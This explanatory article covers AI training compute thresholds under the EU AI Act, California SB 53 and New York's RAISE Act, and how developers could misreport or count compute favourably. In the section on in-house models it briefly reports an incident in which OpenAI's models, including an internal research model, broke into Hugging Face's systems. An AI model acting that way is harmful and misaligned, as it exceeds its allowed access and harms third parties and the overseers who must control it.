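# Misreporting and AI Training Compute Thresholds

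## What a training compute threshold is and what crossing it triggers

A training compute threshold is a legally set amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence model, above which the developer has additional duties. Training is the long process in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model predicts its data well. The European Union, California and New York have adopted such thresholds, and the US federal government had one from October 2023 to January 2025. None of these authorities measures the computation itself. The developer calculates the figure and uses it to decide whether to notify a regulator. If the figure is too low, a powerful model can fall outside the rules without anyone outside the company noticing.

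Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Laws count the total over all of training, whereas chip makers advertise a rate per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make the chip's rate its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip that performs at most 312 trillion operations per second in one widely used number format, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 A100s to reach 10^25 FLOP, the main European threshold, in a week. It would need more in practice, because no training run keeps its chips at peak speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting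 newer chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, assuming what they call an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

### The case for compute and the case against it

Legislators want to regulate the chance of large-scale harm, but nobody can measure that chance directly from a model before its release. Compute is an input proxy, meaning a quantity that goes into an activity and stands in for its outcome. Heim and Koessler explain why compute might serve as a proxy for risk. More training compute goes with lower loss (the error in a model's predictions), a relation researchers have described in formulas called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability goes with greater risk, since people can misuse a capable model for worse purposes and will rely on it more heavily. None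 of these links is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call the result a "very crude proxy for risk".

Heim and Koessler base their argument at least as much on convenience. A developer can easily calculate training compute from the model's design or from records of hardware use. It can do so before training begins, and already has reason to because large runs are expensive. Training compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Outsiders can in principle verify the figure, because a cloud company that rents out the chips can see how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's architecture or data. Measures closer to risk, such as tests of what a model can do, are available later and cost more. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve scrutiny, and that evaluations of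 those models should then determine which precautions they need.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute thresholds work even as a filter. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over a larger or smaller number. She points to small models that outperform far larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Better data and training methods account for much of this, as does extra computation when a model is used, which a count of training operations does not include.

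Hooker compares models by parameter count, but training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model trained for a long time can be closer to a large one in compute than in size. She also compares models from different years. A small model from 2024 may beat a large one from 2022 while the best model of each year is still among those that took the most compute to train. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* relies on this pattern to defend the thresholds. Hooker's evidence is stronger against using compute to rank models by danger than against using it to find the few models at the frontier. She has the stronger case on whether the numbers are arbitrary, since Heim and Koessler accept that the risk at any given amount of compute is highly uncertain and that a threshold can catch too many models or too few.

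The policy writer Dean Ball has a different complaint about incentives. Some US banking rules depend on a bank's size, but banks generally want to grow. Compute is a cost, and Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that developers would use less of it even without a regulator. A threshold gives them another reason to do so. He sees two ways for a government to respond and likes neither. If it keeps raising the threshold to follow the frontier, the rules will cover only the largest firms, while others reach the same capabilities with less compute. If it leaves the threshold where it is, much of the industry will come under supervision as computing gets cheaper.

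Heim and Koessler would reply that compute is hard to circumvent, because with a given architecture and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker and so less risky model. That seems right for developers that actually use less, but a developer that uses 2 × 10^25 operations and reports only half of them loses no capability. The only protection against a false figure on Heim and Koessler's list is outside verification. They describe this as something compute providers could do, but under the laws that now apply, the figure originates with the developer.

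### The thresholds in late 2026

| Rule | Line | Status in October 2026 | Who declares, to whom and when | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Duties apply since August 2025 | The provider keeps the figure in its technical documentation and gives it to the EU's AI Office on request | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
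| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | In force, unrevised | The provider notifies the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the line or of learning that it will | Model evaluations, assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | The developer judges for itself whether the law covers it; it files no compute figure | Transparency report with each new model, incident reports to the state; for large developers also a published safety framework |
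| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers register with the state | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models of biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | The company notified the federal government of ongoing or planned training | Reports on the security of the model, results of safety tests |

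The lower of the two European thresholds helps to decide whether a model is "general-purpose". It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the Act and do not bind the courts. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final text, the Commission raised the figure from 10^22 to 10^23 and made it an "indicative criterion", which a model meets only if it can also produce language, or images or video from text. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* adds that a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. The threshold is low, and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models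 at that level and another 126 that might be.

The Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10^25, which brings the heavier duties. A provider has to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold, or earlier if it knows that the model will. Since companies plan their compute use before they start training, the notification period can begin before training ends. The Commission receives notifications only from providers who place themselves above the threshold, so under-reporting in Europe will mostly take the form of missing notifications.

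France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its compute threshold to spare local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission could change the threshold alone by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, according to the same report. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission had still not committed to a decision, with tens of models about to cross the threshold. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September 2026 survey of the thresholds, still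 lists 10^25 as the figure in force. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

In the United States, training compute thresholds now come from state law. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on entering office, and Congress has not replaced it with a statute that contains such a threshold. California adopted SB 53 after its governor vetoed an earlier bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047. Illinois legislators have taken up a bill that also uses one, SB 315. California and New York combine the compute threshold with a condition on the developer's revenue. In California, the revenue condition determines which developers count as large and owe the full set of duties.

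SB 53 relies the most on developers to classify themselves. A developer that believes it has stayed under 10^26 operations does not have to tell anyone, and the state has no list of developers that came close to the threshold to check.

### Above the line but harmless, below it but covered

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but Article 52 of the AI Act lets its provider contest that presumption. The provider must submit arguments with its notification showing that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Because the dispute is about the model's risk, a provider that takes this route still reports compute above the threshold.

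The Commission may also designate a model as one with systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, according to the guidelines reproduced in PPC Land (2025). These criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, benchmark results, and reach, which the annex presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, and it may designate a model that the provider should have reported but did not. Six months after a designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

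Both procedures reduce the incentive to report a false compute figure. A provider with a large but harmless model has a lawful way to avoid the extra obligations, and one that declares 9.9 × 10^24 operations may still face them. How much the incentive falls depends on whether the Commission learns of the model, which is easier with a popular chatbot than with a system that a company uses only on its own premises. California has neither procedure, so the compute threshold alone determines which models are covered.

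Whether the European rules cover models that a company keeps in-house became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's own report gave an internal research model the broadest confirmed role in the incident, and argues that companies cannot assume a model they never release is out of scope. Placing a model on the market triggers most of the duties, and a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act) exempts a model used purely for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the same recital gives Andrš some support by adding that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals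 guide interpretation without creating duties of their own, so the question remains open, and Ansari finds that the application of the rules to internal use is undeveloped in practice. California, by contrast, explicitly requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Three ways of staying below the line, and a problem that involves no gaming

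A developer can avoid a threshold's requirements by misreporting its training compute, counting it favourably or actually changing how it trains the model. All three can be called "gaming", but they leave different evidence and need different remedies.

Misreporting means declaring a figure that is false under the rule's definition. For example, a developer misreports if its records show 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, counted as the AI Act requires, but it writes 9 × 10^24 in its documentation and sends no notification. An inspector with access to the records could prove that the reported figure is false.

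A developer counts favourably when it truthfully declares a figure that the rule permits, though another reasonable count would give a higher one. Hooker warned in 2024 that the policies of the time left key details of the measurement open, and Heim and Koessler agreed that no standard method existed. Near a threshold, the result can depend on whether the count includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute of the main run, and up to about 14% in the largest case that Heim and Koessler knew of, leaving aside a small robotics model. If the main run uses 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning adds 14%, the total is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which crosses a threshold of 10^25. Under a rule that says nothing about fine-tuning, the developer may honestly declare the lower number. The AI Act's recitals name fine-tuning among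 the activities that count, so in Europe the same declaration would be misreporting.

In real adjustment, the developer changes the activity itself so that the declared figure is true. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes one method, distillation, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses it to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable but takes less than 10^25 FLOP. Whether the teacher's compute should count towards the student's again depends on the counting rules. Fenwick doubts that the method would work in Europe anyway, because Article 51 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to judge a model's capabilities by benchmarks and other technical tools.

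An audit would not catch that developer, because its figures are accurate. Nor would an audit address the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, which would weaken the thresholds even if every developer were honest and made no attempt to avoid the law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, both for language models and for image classifiers. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about two and a half years. Heim and Koessler treat this as natural progress, separate from circumvention. The distinction is sound, but it depends on the developer's motive. A firm that finds a training method that needs less compute, and so ends up at 8 × 10^24, may have wanted to save money, avoid the Commission, or both. Ball's point about cost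 suggests that the firm will always be able to say it was saving money.

The compute used to run a model raises the same difficulty. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a developer could take a model trained below the threshold and let it work much longer on each question, so that it matches models trained above the threshold. The essay acknowledges that a model of the GPT-4 generation might make little use of 100,000 times the usual compute. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. All the thresholds in the table count training compute and exclude the compute used to answer questions.

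The price of computation is also falling, which has the opposite effect of bringing more models over a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26. Over time, many models above the threshold come to be unremarkable, while models below it gain the capabilities that led legislators to set it. A regulator worried about the burden would raise the threshold and one worried about capability would lower it, and Heim and Koessler accept that the right direction is not obvious.

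## How training compute is estimated and how wide the error is

Developers have to estimate their training compute. Programs called profilers count operations as software runs, but Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that they can be very inaccurate and omit some operations. The annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines describes two ways to calculate the total, one based on the chips and the other on the model. Providers may use either, or any other method that is accurate enough.

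### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, and H one chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

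The first three numbers come from the developer's records and the chip maker's data sheet. Utilisation is harder to establish. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) puts typical utilisation for training language models at 20% to 60%. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills in its database of models, gives a narrower range of 30% to 50% for large training runs.

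Even the narrower range is too wide to settle whether a training run near a threshold crosses it. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second, for 20 days. At full speed they would perform 2.73 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation the total is about 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP, above the main European threshold of 10^25, and at 35% it is about 9.6 × 10^24, below it. The run reaches the threshold at about 36.6% utilisation. Across Epoch AI's utilisation range, the same run could have used anywhere from 8.2 × 10^24 to 1.37 × 10^25 FLOP.

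Utilisation and running time also have to cover the same period. Engineers often quote the utilisation of a run that is going smoothly, which leaves out crashes and restarts. If a developer multiplies that figure by all the hours it occupied the chips, the total is too high. The total is too low if the developer averages utilisation over the whole period, including stoppages, but counts only the productive hours. The Commission's definition avoids both errors by using average utilisation over the duration of use.

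### Number formats and the peak speed

A chip's peak speed depends on the format in which it stores numbers. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 × 10^12 operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and at about twice that, 1,979 × 10^12, in FP8, an 8-bit format. Developers have begun to use FP8 for training.

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does the same in its *Issue Brief*, arguing that capability depends mainly on the total number of operations. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training should therefore declare twice as much compute if the chips, training time and utilisation stay the same.

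A compute estimate comes out at half the true figure if the developer measures utilisation against a chip's FP8 peak speed but multiplies it by the BF16 peak, which is half as high. A run that used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in FP8 would then be estimated at 8 × 10^24. The result looks plausible, and only someone who knows which format the developer used would notice the mistake. Counting operations inconsistently can cause a similar error. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, which chip makers count as two operations and some profilers count as one. Mixing the two conventions also changes the result by a factor of two.

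Many training runs use more than one number format. The slower, high-precision steps are usually a negligible part of the work, so the estimate can use the peak speed of the format used for the large matrix multiplications. When one chip runs two jobs at once in different formats, however, its utilisation record does not separate them. Erben and colleagues would then use the peak speed of the smallest format in use, accepting that this may overstate the total.

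### Counting from the model

The architecture method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model's design requires. For large dense language models, meaning those that use all their parameters on every piece of text, the Commission gives an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or word fragments that developers split text into. If the model trains on the same text twice, those tokens count twice.

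The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model processes the token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This takes two calculations for each layer, one for the layer's own parameters and one for the error to pass back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

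The formula can be applied without records from the run, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a family of language models, describes how Meta chose the size of its largest model to fit a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated that the best use of the budget was a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. It then settled on 405 billion parameters.

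The approximation omits some of the computation in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the same text. The omitted computation grows with the length of the text. A footnote in the guidelines treats it as negligible if the model's number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of input tokens. A model with a billion parameters would pass this test with inputs of up to about 12 billion tokens, so the footnote was probably meant to refer to the model's width (how many numbers represent each token), which is far smaller than its number of parameters. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if developers start training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

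A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, the developer should set P to the number of active parameters, meaning those that the model uses for a given token. If a model has 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25, fifteen times as much and well over the European threshold.

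The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models. Other models fall under its general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Researchers already routinely count active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, does so when it estimates the compute used to train other groups' models. The hardware method needs no adjustment for inactive parameters because idle experts take up no computing time.

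### Both methods applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Few developers publish enough to try both methods on a large model. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* gives its training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture method yields 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's compute budget.

For the hardware method, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* repeats Meta's figure of 30.84 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. That equals about 78 days on 16,384 H100s, the most Meta used at once. At peak BF16 speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. A total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations therefore implies that they averaged about 34.5% of their peak speed.

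Meta reports higher utilisation than that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% for a later stage with much longer texts. Multiplying the GPU-hours by these percentages produces larger totals than the architecture method does:

| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens, simple formula | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Detailed count that allows for text length | 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP |
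| GPU-hours at 38% utilisation | 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPU-hours at 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPU-hours at 43% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

Part of the gap comes from the simple formula. The detailed count by Erben and colleagues, in the second row, is about 6% higher than the formula's result, although only about 5% of the training used very long texts. This raises the implied utilisation to 37%, close to the bottom of Meta's range. The rest of the gap may reflect stoppages, or work such as fine-tuning that Meta included in the GPU-hours but not in its utilisation figures. Hardware failures explain little of it, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced the run's utilisation by only about 1%.

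These differences don't affect Llama's legal position, because every figure in the table is well above 10^25. For a model trained with a quarter of the compute, the estimates would range from 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.18 × 10^25, and whether the provider had to notify the Commission would depend on the choice of calculation.

### The permitted margin of 30%

The European Commission accepts any method whose result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. This margin covers all sources of error combined. The Commission allows it because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for instance before training is complete. It expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty.

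The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so a report just under 10^25 FLOP is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider can therefore exceed the threshold by about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, send no notification and still meet the Commission's standard of accuracy.

That margin is about right for honest uncertainty over utilisation. A developer that assumes 40% will be within it if the true figure is between 30% and 50%. One that assumes 35% when the true figure is 50% will not, because the true total is then 43% above its estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's brief is much stricter about simplifications in the calculation, accepting them only if together they change the total by less than 5%. The simple formula slightly missed that standard even for Llama.

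The wording is less clear about a developer that has a good estimate but would prefer a lower one. Suppose its best calculation gives 1.2 × 10^25 and it reports 9.9 × 10^24. The higher figure is 21% above the reported one, so on a literal reading the report is accurate to within 30%. But the margin exists because compute is hard to estimate, and this developer already has a good estimate. The AI Act sets the threshold by the computation used, with no allowance for error, and the guidelines cannot change the Act. The lower report would be favourable counting on the literal reading, but it is misreporting on the better one. A developer's documentation might settle which reading applies, if it includes the first calculation.

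### How far the methods disagree

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of 2, even when some inputs are guesses. A factor of 2 is far outside the Commission's 30% margin. For example, a provider might report 8 × 10^24 FLOP using one method when the other gives 1.6 × 10^25, which is 100% higher.

The factor of 2 appears to come from Epoch AI's article on estimating training compute, which compared the methods on a few older models and found differences of up to 1.7 times. That sample is too small and too old to establish 2 as a firm upper limit, and the Commission's own annex seems to contain a larger disagreement. Its last example is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The architecture method would give the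 same total only if the model had been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex.

The description fits Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* calculates 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP from 9 trillion tokens. If this is the same model, the two estimates differ by a factor of 12 and fall on opposite sides of 10^23, the lower European threshold. Either the chips ran at about 4% of peak speed, or they spent much of their time on work the simple formula does not count. A developer would know which, but an outsider with only the GPU-hours would have to guess, as the Commission did.

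Outsiders' estimates are also generally much less certain. In Epoch AI's database, a "confident" estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction. For "speculative" estimates, including the one for GPT-4, the factor is 31. These ranges don't show how accurate a developer can be with its own records. According to Epoch AI, an estimate is unambiguous once the type and number of chips, the training time, the number format and the utilisation are all known.

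### Which method suits a regulator

The JRC study recommends the hardware method as the main one for regulation. It is simple, and it works for any training technique, including those in which a model runs many times before each change to its parameters. It also protects trade secrets better, because the architecture method requires a developer to disclose its model's design and dataset size, which Erben and colleagues consider more sensitive than utilisation. They add that cloud companies could help confirm a rough hardware estimate.

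Epoch AI recommends the architecture method where possible because utilisation is hard to estimate, and the Frontier Model Forum also calls the architecture method the more precise of the two methods. Epoch AI works mostly from published papers, which often omit utilisation, whereas a regulator would ask the company that ran the chips.

Under Nvidia's instructions for testing Llama 3.1 405B, utilisation is the number of operations the model requires in each training step, divided by the time the step took, the number of chips and their peak speed. The number of operations comes from the model's architecture. If a developer puts the resulting percentage into the hardware formula, the chips, seconds and peak speed cancel out, leaving the architecture estimate. An error in the count of operations then appears in both figures, which limits the value of comparing them. The regulator can confirm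 the number of chips and the running time but has to trust the developer on utilisation, the one input that moved the 20-day example across the threshold.

Another weakness of the hardware method depends on what the law counts. The method adds up everything the chips did, so it cannot separate activities that share the same hardware. It also misses work done on other companies' machines, such as generating data that a developer buys from a model it can reach only over the internet. Erben and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers not to exclude particular techniques from the total. They conclude that if the law does exclude some, only the architecture method can separate the operations that count from those that do not.

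## Which computation the rules count and which they leave out

European law excludes more computation for its lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, than for its upper one, 10^25 FLOP. For the lower threshold, the European Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the upper one, it counts a broader total that the AI Act calls cumulative. According to a recital, this total includes computation for activities meant to make the model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training (the long main run), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model).

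The Commission's general rule is that providers should account for all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of what to include and what to leave out rather than a complete list, because training methods vary too much and change too fast. It warns that the exclusions may change.

### The Commission's list

Providers should count every operation that directly contributes to parameter updates, whether in pre-training or later. They should also count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples they discard. If a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the provider counts the compute for all 100. A provider that merges the parameters, or weights, of several models, or starts from an existing model's weights, also counts the compute used to produce those weights.

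The Commission gives a reason for some of its exclusions but not for others:

| Left out | What it is | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public synthetic data | Model-generated data that anyone can access | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Tests of a model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | They diagnose the model without improving it |
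| Exploratory research and failed experiments | For example, trials of new training techniques | They improve the model only through what people learn from them |
| Parent models in distillation | The training of a model whose outputs the new model learns from | None stated |
| Reward models and other auxiliary models | The training of models that, for example, score the new model's answers so that it can learn from the scores | None stated |
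| Recomputed activations | Intermediate results that the computer discards to save memory and then calculates again | None stated |

The rules probably leave out recomputed activations because recomputing them adds work without improving the model. The backward pass needs these intermediate results from the forward pass, but a computer short of memory can discard them and run the forward calculation again. Doing this throughout would raise the work from about six operations per parameter and token to about eight, an increase of a third. A developer that calculates its figure from its chips' activity may therefore subtract these operations.

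The Commission leaves out the computation used to train parent models and reward models, but not the computation used to run them. If a developer uses a large private model to write training data for a smaller one, the developer counts the computation used to write the data but not the computation used to train the large model.

Some of the exclusions could let a developer report a lower total. Compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if the data is publicly accessible, and the Commission sets no condition on who generated the data or when it became public. A developer could generate data privately, train on it, then publish it and exclude the compute. The stated reason for the exclusion would not apply, since a developer can easily recognise its own data. The line between discarded samples, which count, and failed experiments with synthetic data, which do not, is also unclear.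 A developer that generates ten batches of data and uses one might describe the other nine as either.

How a developer reuses an earlier model can change the count by much more. The compute used to train the earlier model counts if the developer starts the new model from its weights, but not if the developer trains the new model from scratch on its outputs. This exclusion applies even where the model producing the outputs "coincides with the concerned model", which probably refers to self-distillation, where a model learns from its own outputs. Read literally, the exclusion would let a developer leave out the main training run of the model it is declaring. The rule that all parameter updates count should prevent that, but the Commission does not say which rule prevails.

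Outsiders may never learn how such cases end. The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It expects to continue these discussions now that it can impose fines, and to use its formal powers when discussion fails.

### One model, three totals

Consider an invented model close to the threshold. Its developer also trained the parent model, and has kept both the parent and the synthetic data private. The amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP:

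| Activity | Parameter updates alone | The Commission's list | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Post-training | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Private synthetic data | – | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reward model | – | – | 0.2 |
| Failed experiments | – | – | 4.0 |
| Parent model | – | – | 30.0 |
| **Total** | **9.5** | **10.7** | **44.9** |

Counting parameter updates alone gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Under the Commission's list, the synthetic data also counts, which brings the total to 1.07 × 10^25, so the provider has to notify. If everything counts, the total is 4.49 × 10^25, more than four times the threshold.

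The amount of synthetic data in the example, equal to 15% of pre-training, is plausible. In an essay, Epoch AI and contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter put the figure for Microsoft's phi-4 at about 25% and describe that model as an extreme case.

A developer that left out the compute used to generate the synthetic data and declared 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be misreporting under the Commission's list. Its figure would still fall within the permitted 30% margin, since the full total is only 13% higher. If the developer published the data first, the list would permit the lower figure for the same model.

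### When another company modifies the model

A company that adapts someone else's model does not usually become its provider. The Commission treats it as one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It considers a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to be an indication of such a change. The Commission expects that a modification of this size will also use a significant amount of data, which bears on the duties on copyright and training content. It also says that if the original model had systemic risk, the first provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the modification would change that risk.

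The limit is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. A company that cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. If the modification exceeds the limit, the company's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company has to notify the Commission.

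For the largest models, the relative limit is very high. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company could use nearly 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, more than the threshold for an entire model, without becoming a provider.

The rules also leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose a company takes a model that required 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the 10^25 threshold, but the addition is only 22% of the original compute. The company is therefore not a provider under the one-third criterion, and the original developer's model is still below the threshold, so neither company notifies the Commission. The gap exists only if the two companies are independent, because the criterion does not cover a firm that acts on the original provider's behalf. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach a third today and calls the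 criterion "primarily forward-looking".

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has a much shorter definition. The computing power of a frontier model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and learns from how well they score.) The definition does not mention synthetic data, parent models, reward models or failed experiments. A court could still count them, because the definition doesn't state that its list is complete, but a developer could reasonably argue for leaving out anything not listed.

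If every amount in the invented example were ten times larger, a Californian developer could conclude that its model took 9.5 × 10^25 operations and fell outside the law. Counting the synthetic data would bring the total to 1.07 × 10^26, above the threshold. SB 53 has no counterpart to the one-third rule either, and its wording leaves open whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the compute of the original run.

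The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered frontier models and also any model distilled from one, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Distilled models were covered because of their origin, so the law didn't need to add the original model's compute to theirs. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's wording, so the clause is useful here mainly as an example for other lawmakers.

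### The case for counting everything

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count all the computation they use to develop a model. They expect developers to move work into any category that a rule exempts.

The total would include operations the model did not strictly need, such as the multiplications by zero that some training methods produce, and work outside the model's own training, such as curating data or training a parent model. It would also include discarded work, so if a developer trains several versions and releases the best, the compute for all of them would count.

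Casper and colleagues allow two main exemptions. The first is for open resources, such as a model or dataset that the developer downloads for free from someone else. Often nobody can establish how much compute went into them, and the capability they provide is already available to everyone. The exemption would not cover resources that the same developer released shortly before it began work on the new model, and Casper and colleagues suggest a period of six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and then complete it without counting the compute already used. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so that one partner can't publish a half-finished model for the other to complete.

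This exception would largely close the gap for synthetic data in the Commission's list. The developer in the example could no longer leave out 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing its data after training. It could still wait until the six months had passed, although the delay would put it at a disadvantage in such a fast-moving field. The Commission is already stricter than Casper and colleagues on model weights, because it counts the compute used to produce existing weights even if they are openly available.

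The second exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests and testing it for threats to national security. Casper and colleagues do not want a threshold to discourage such work. The Commission also leaves out the tests, but it counts teaching a model to refuse requests because that changes the model's parameters. Erben and colleagues advise against any exemption for safety training because it is hard to separate from capability training and can make a model more capable.

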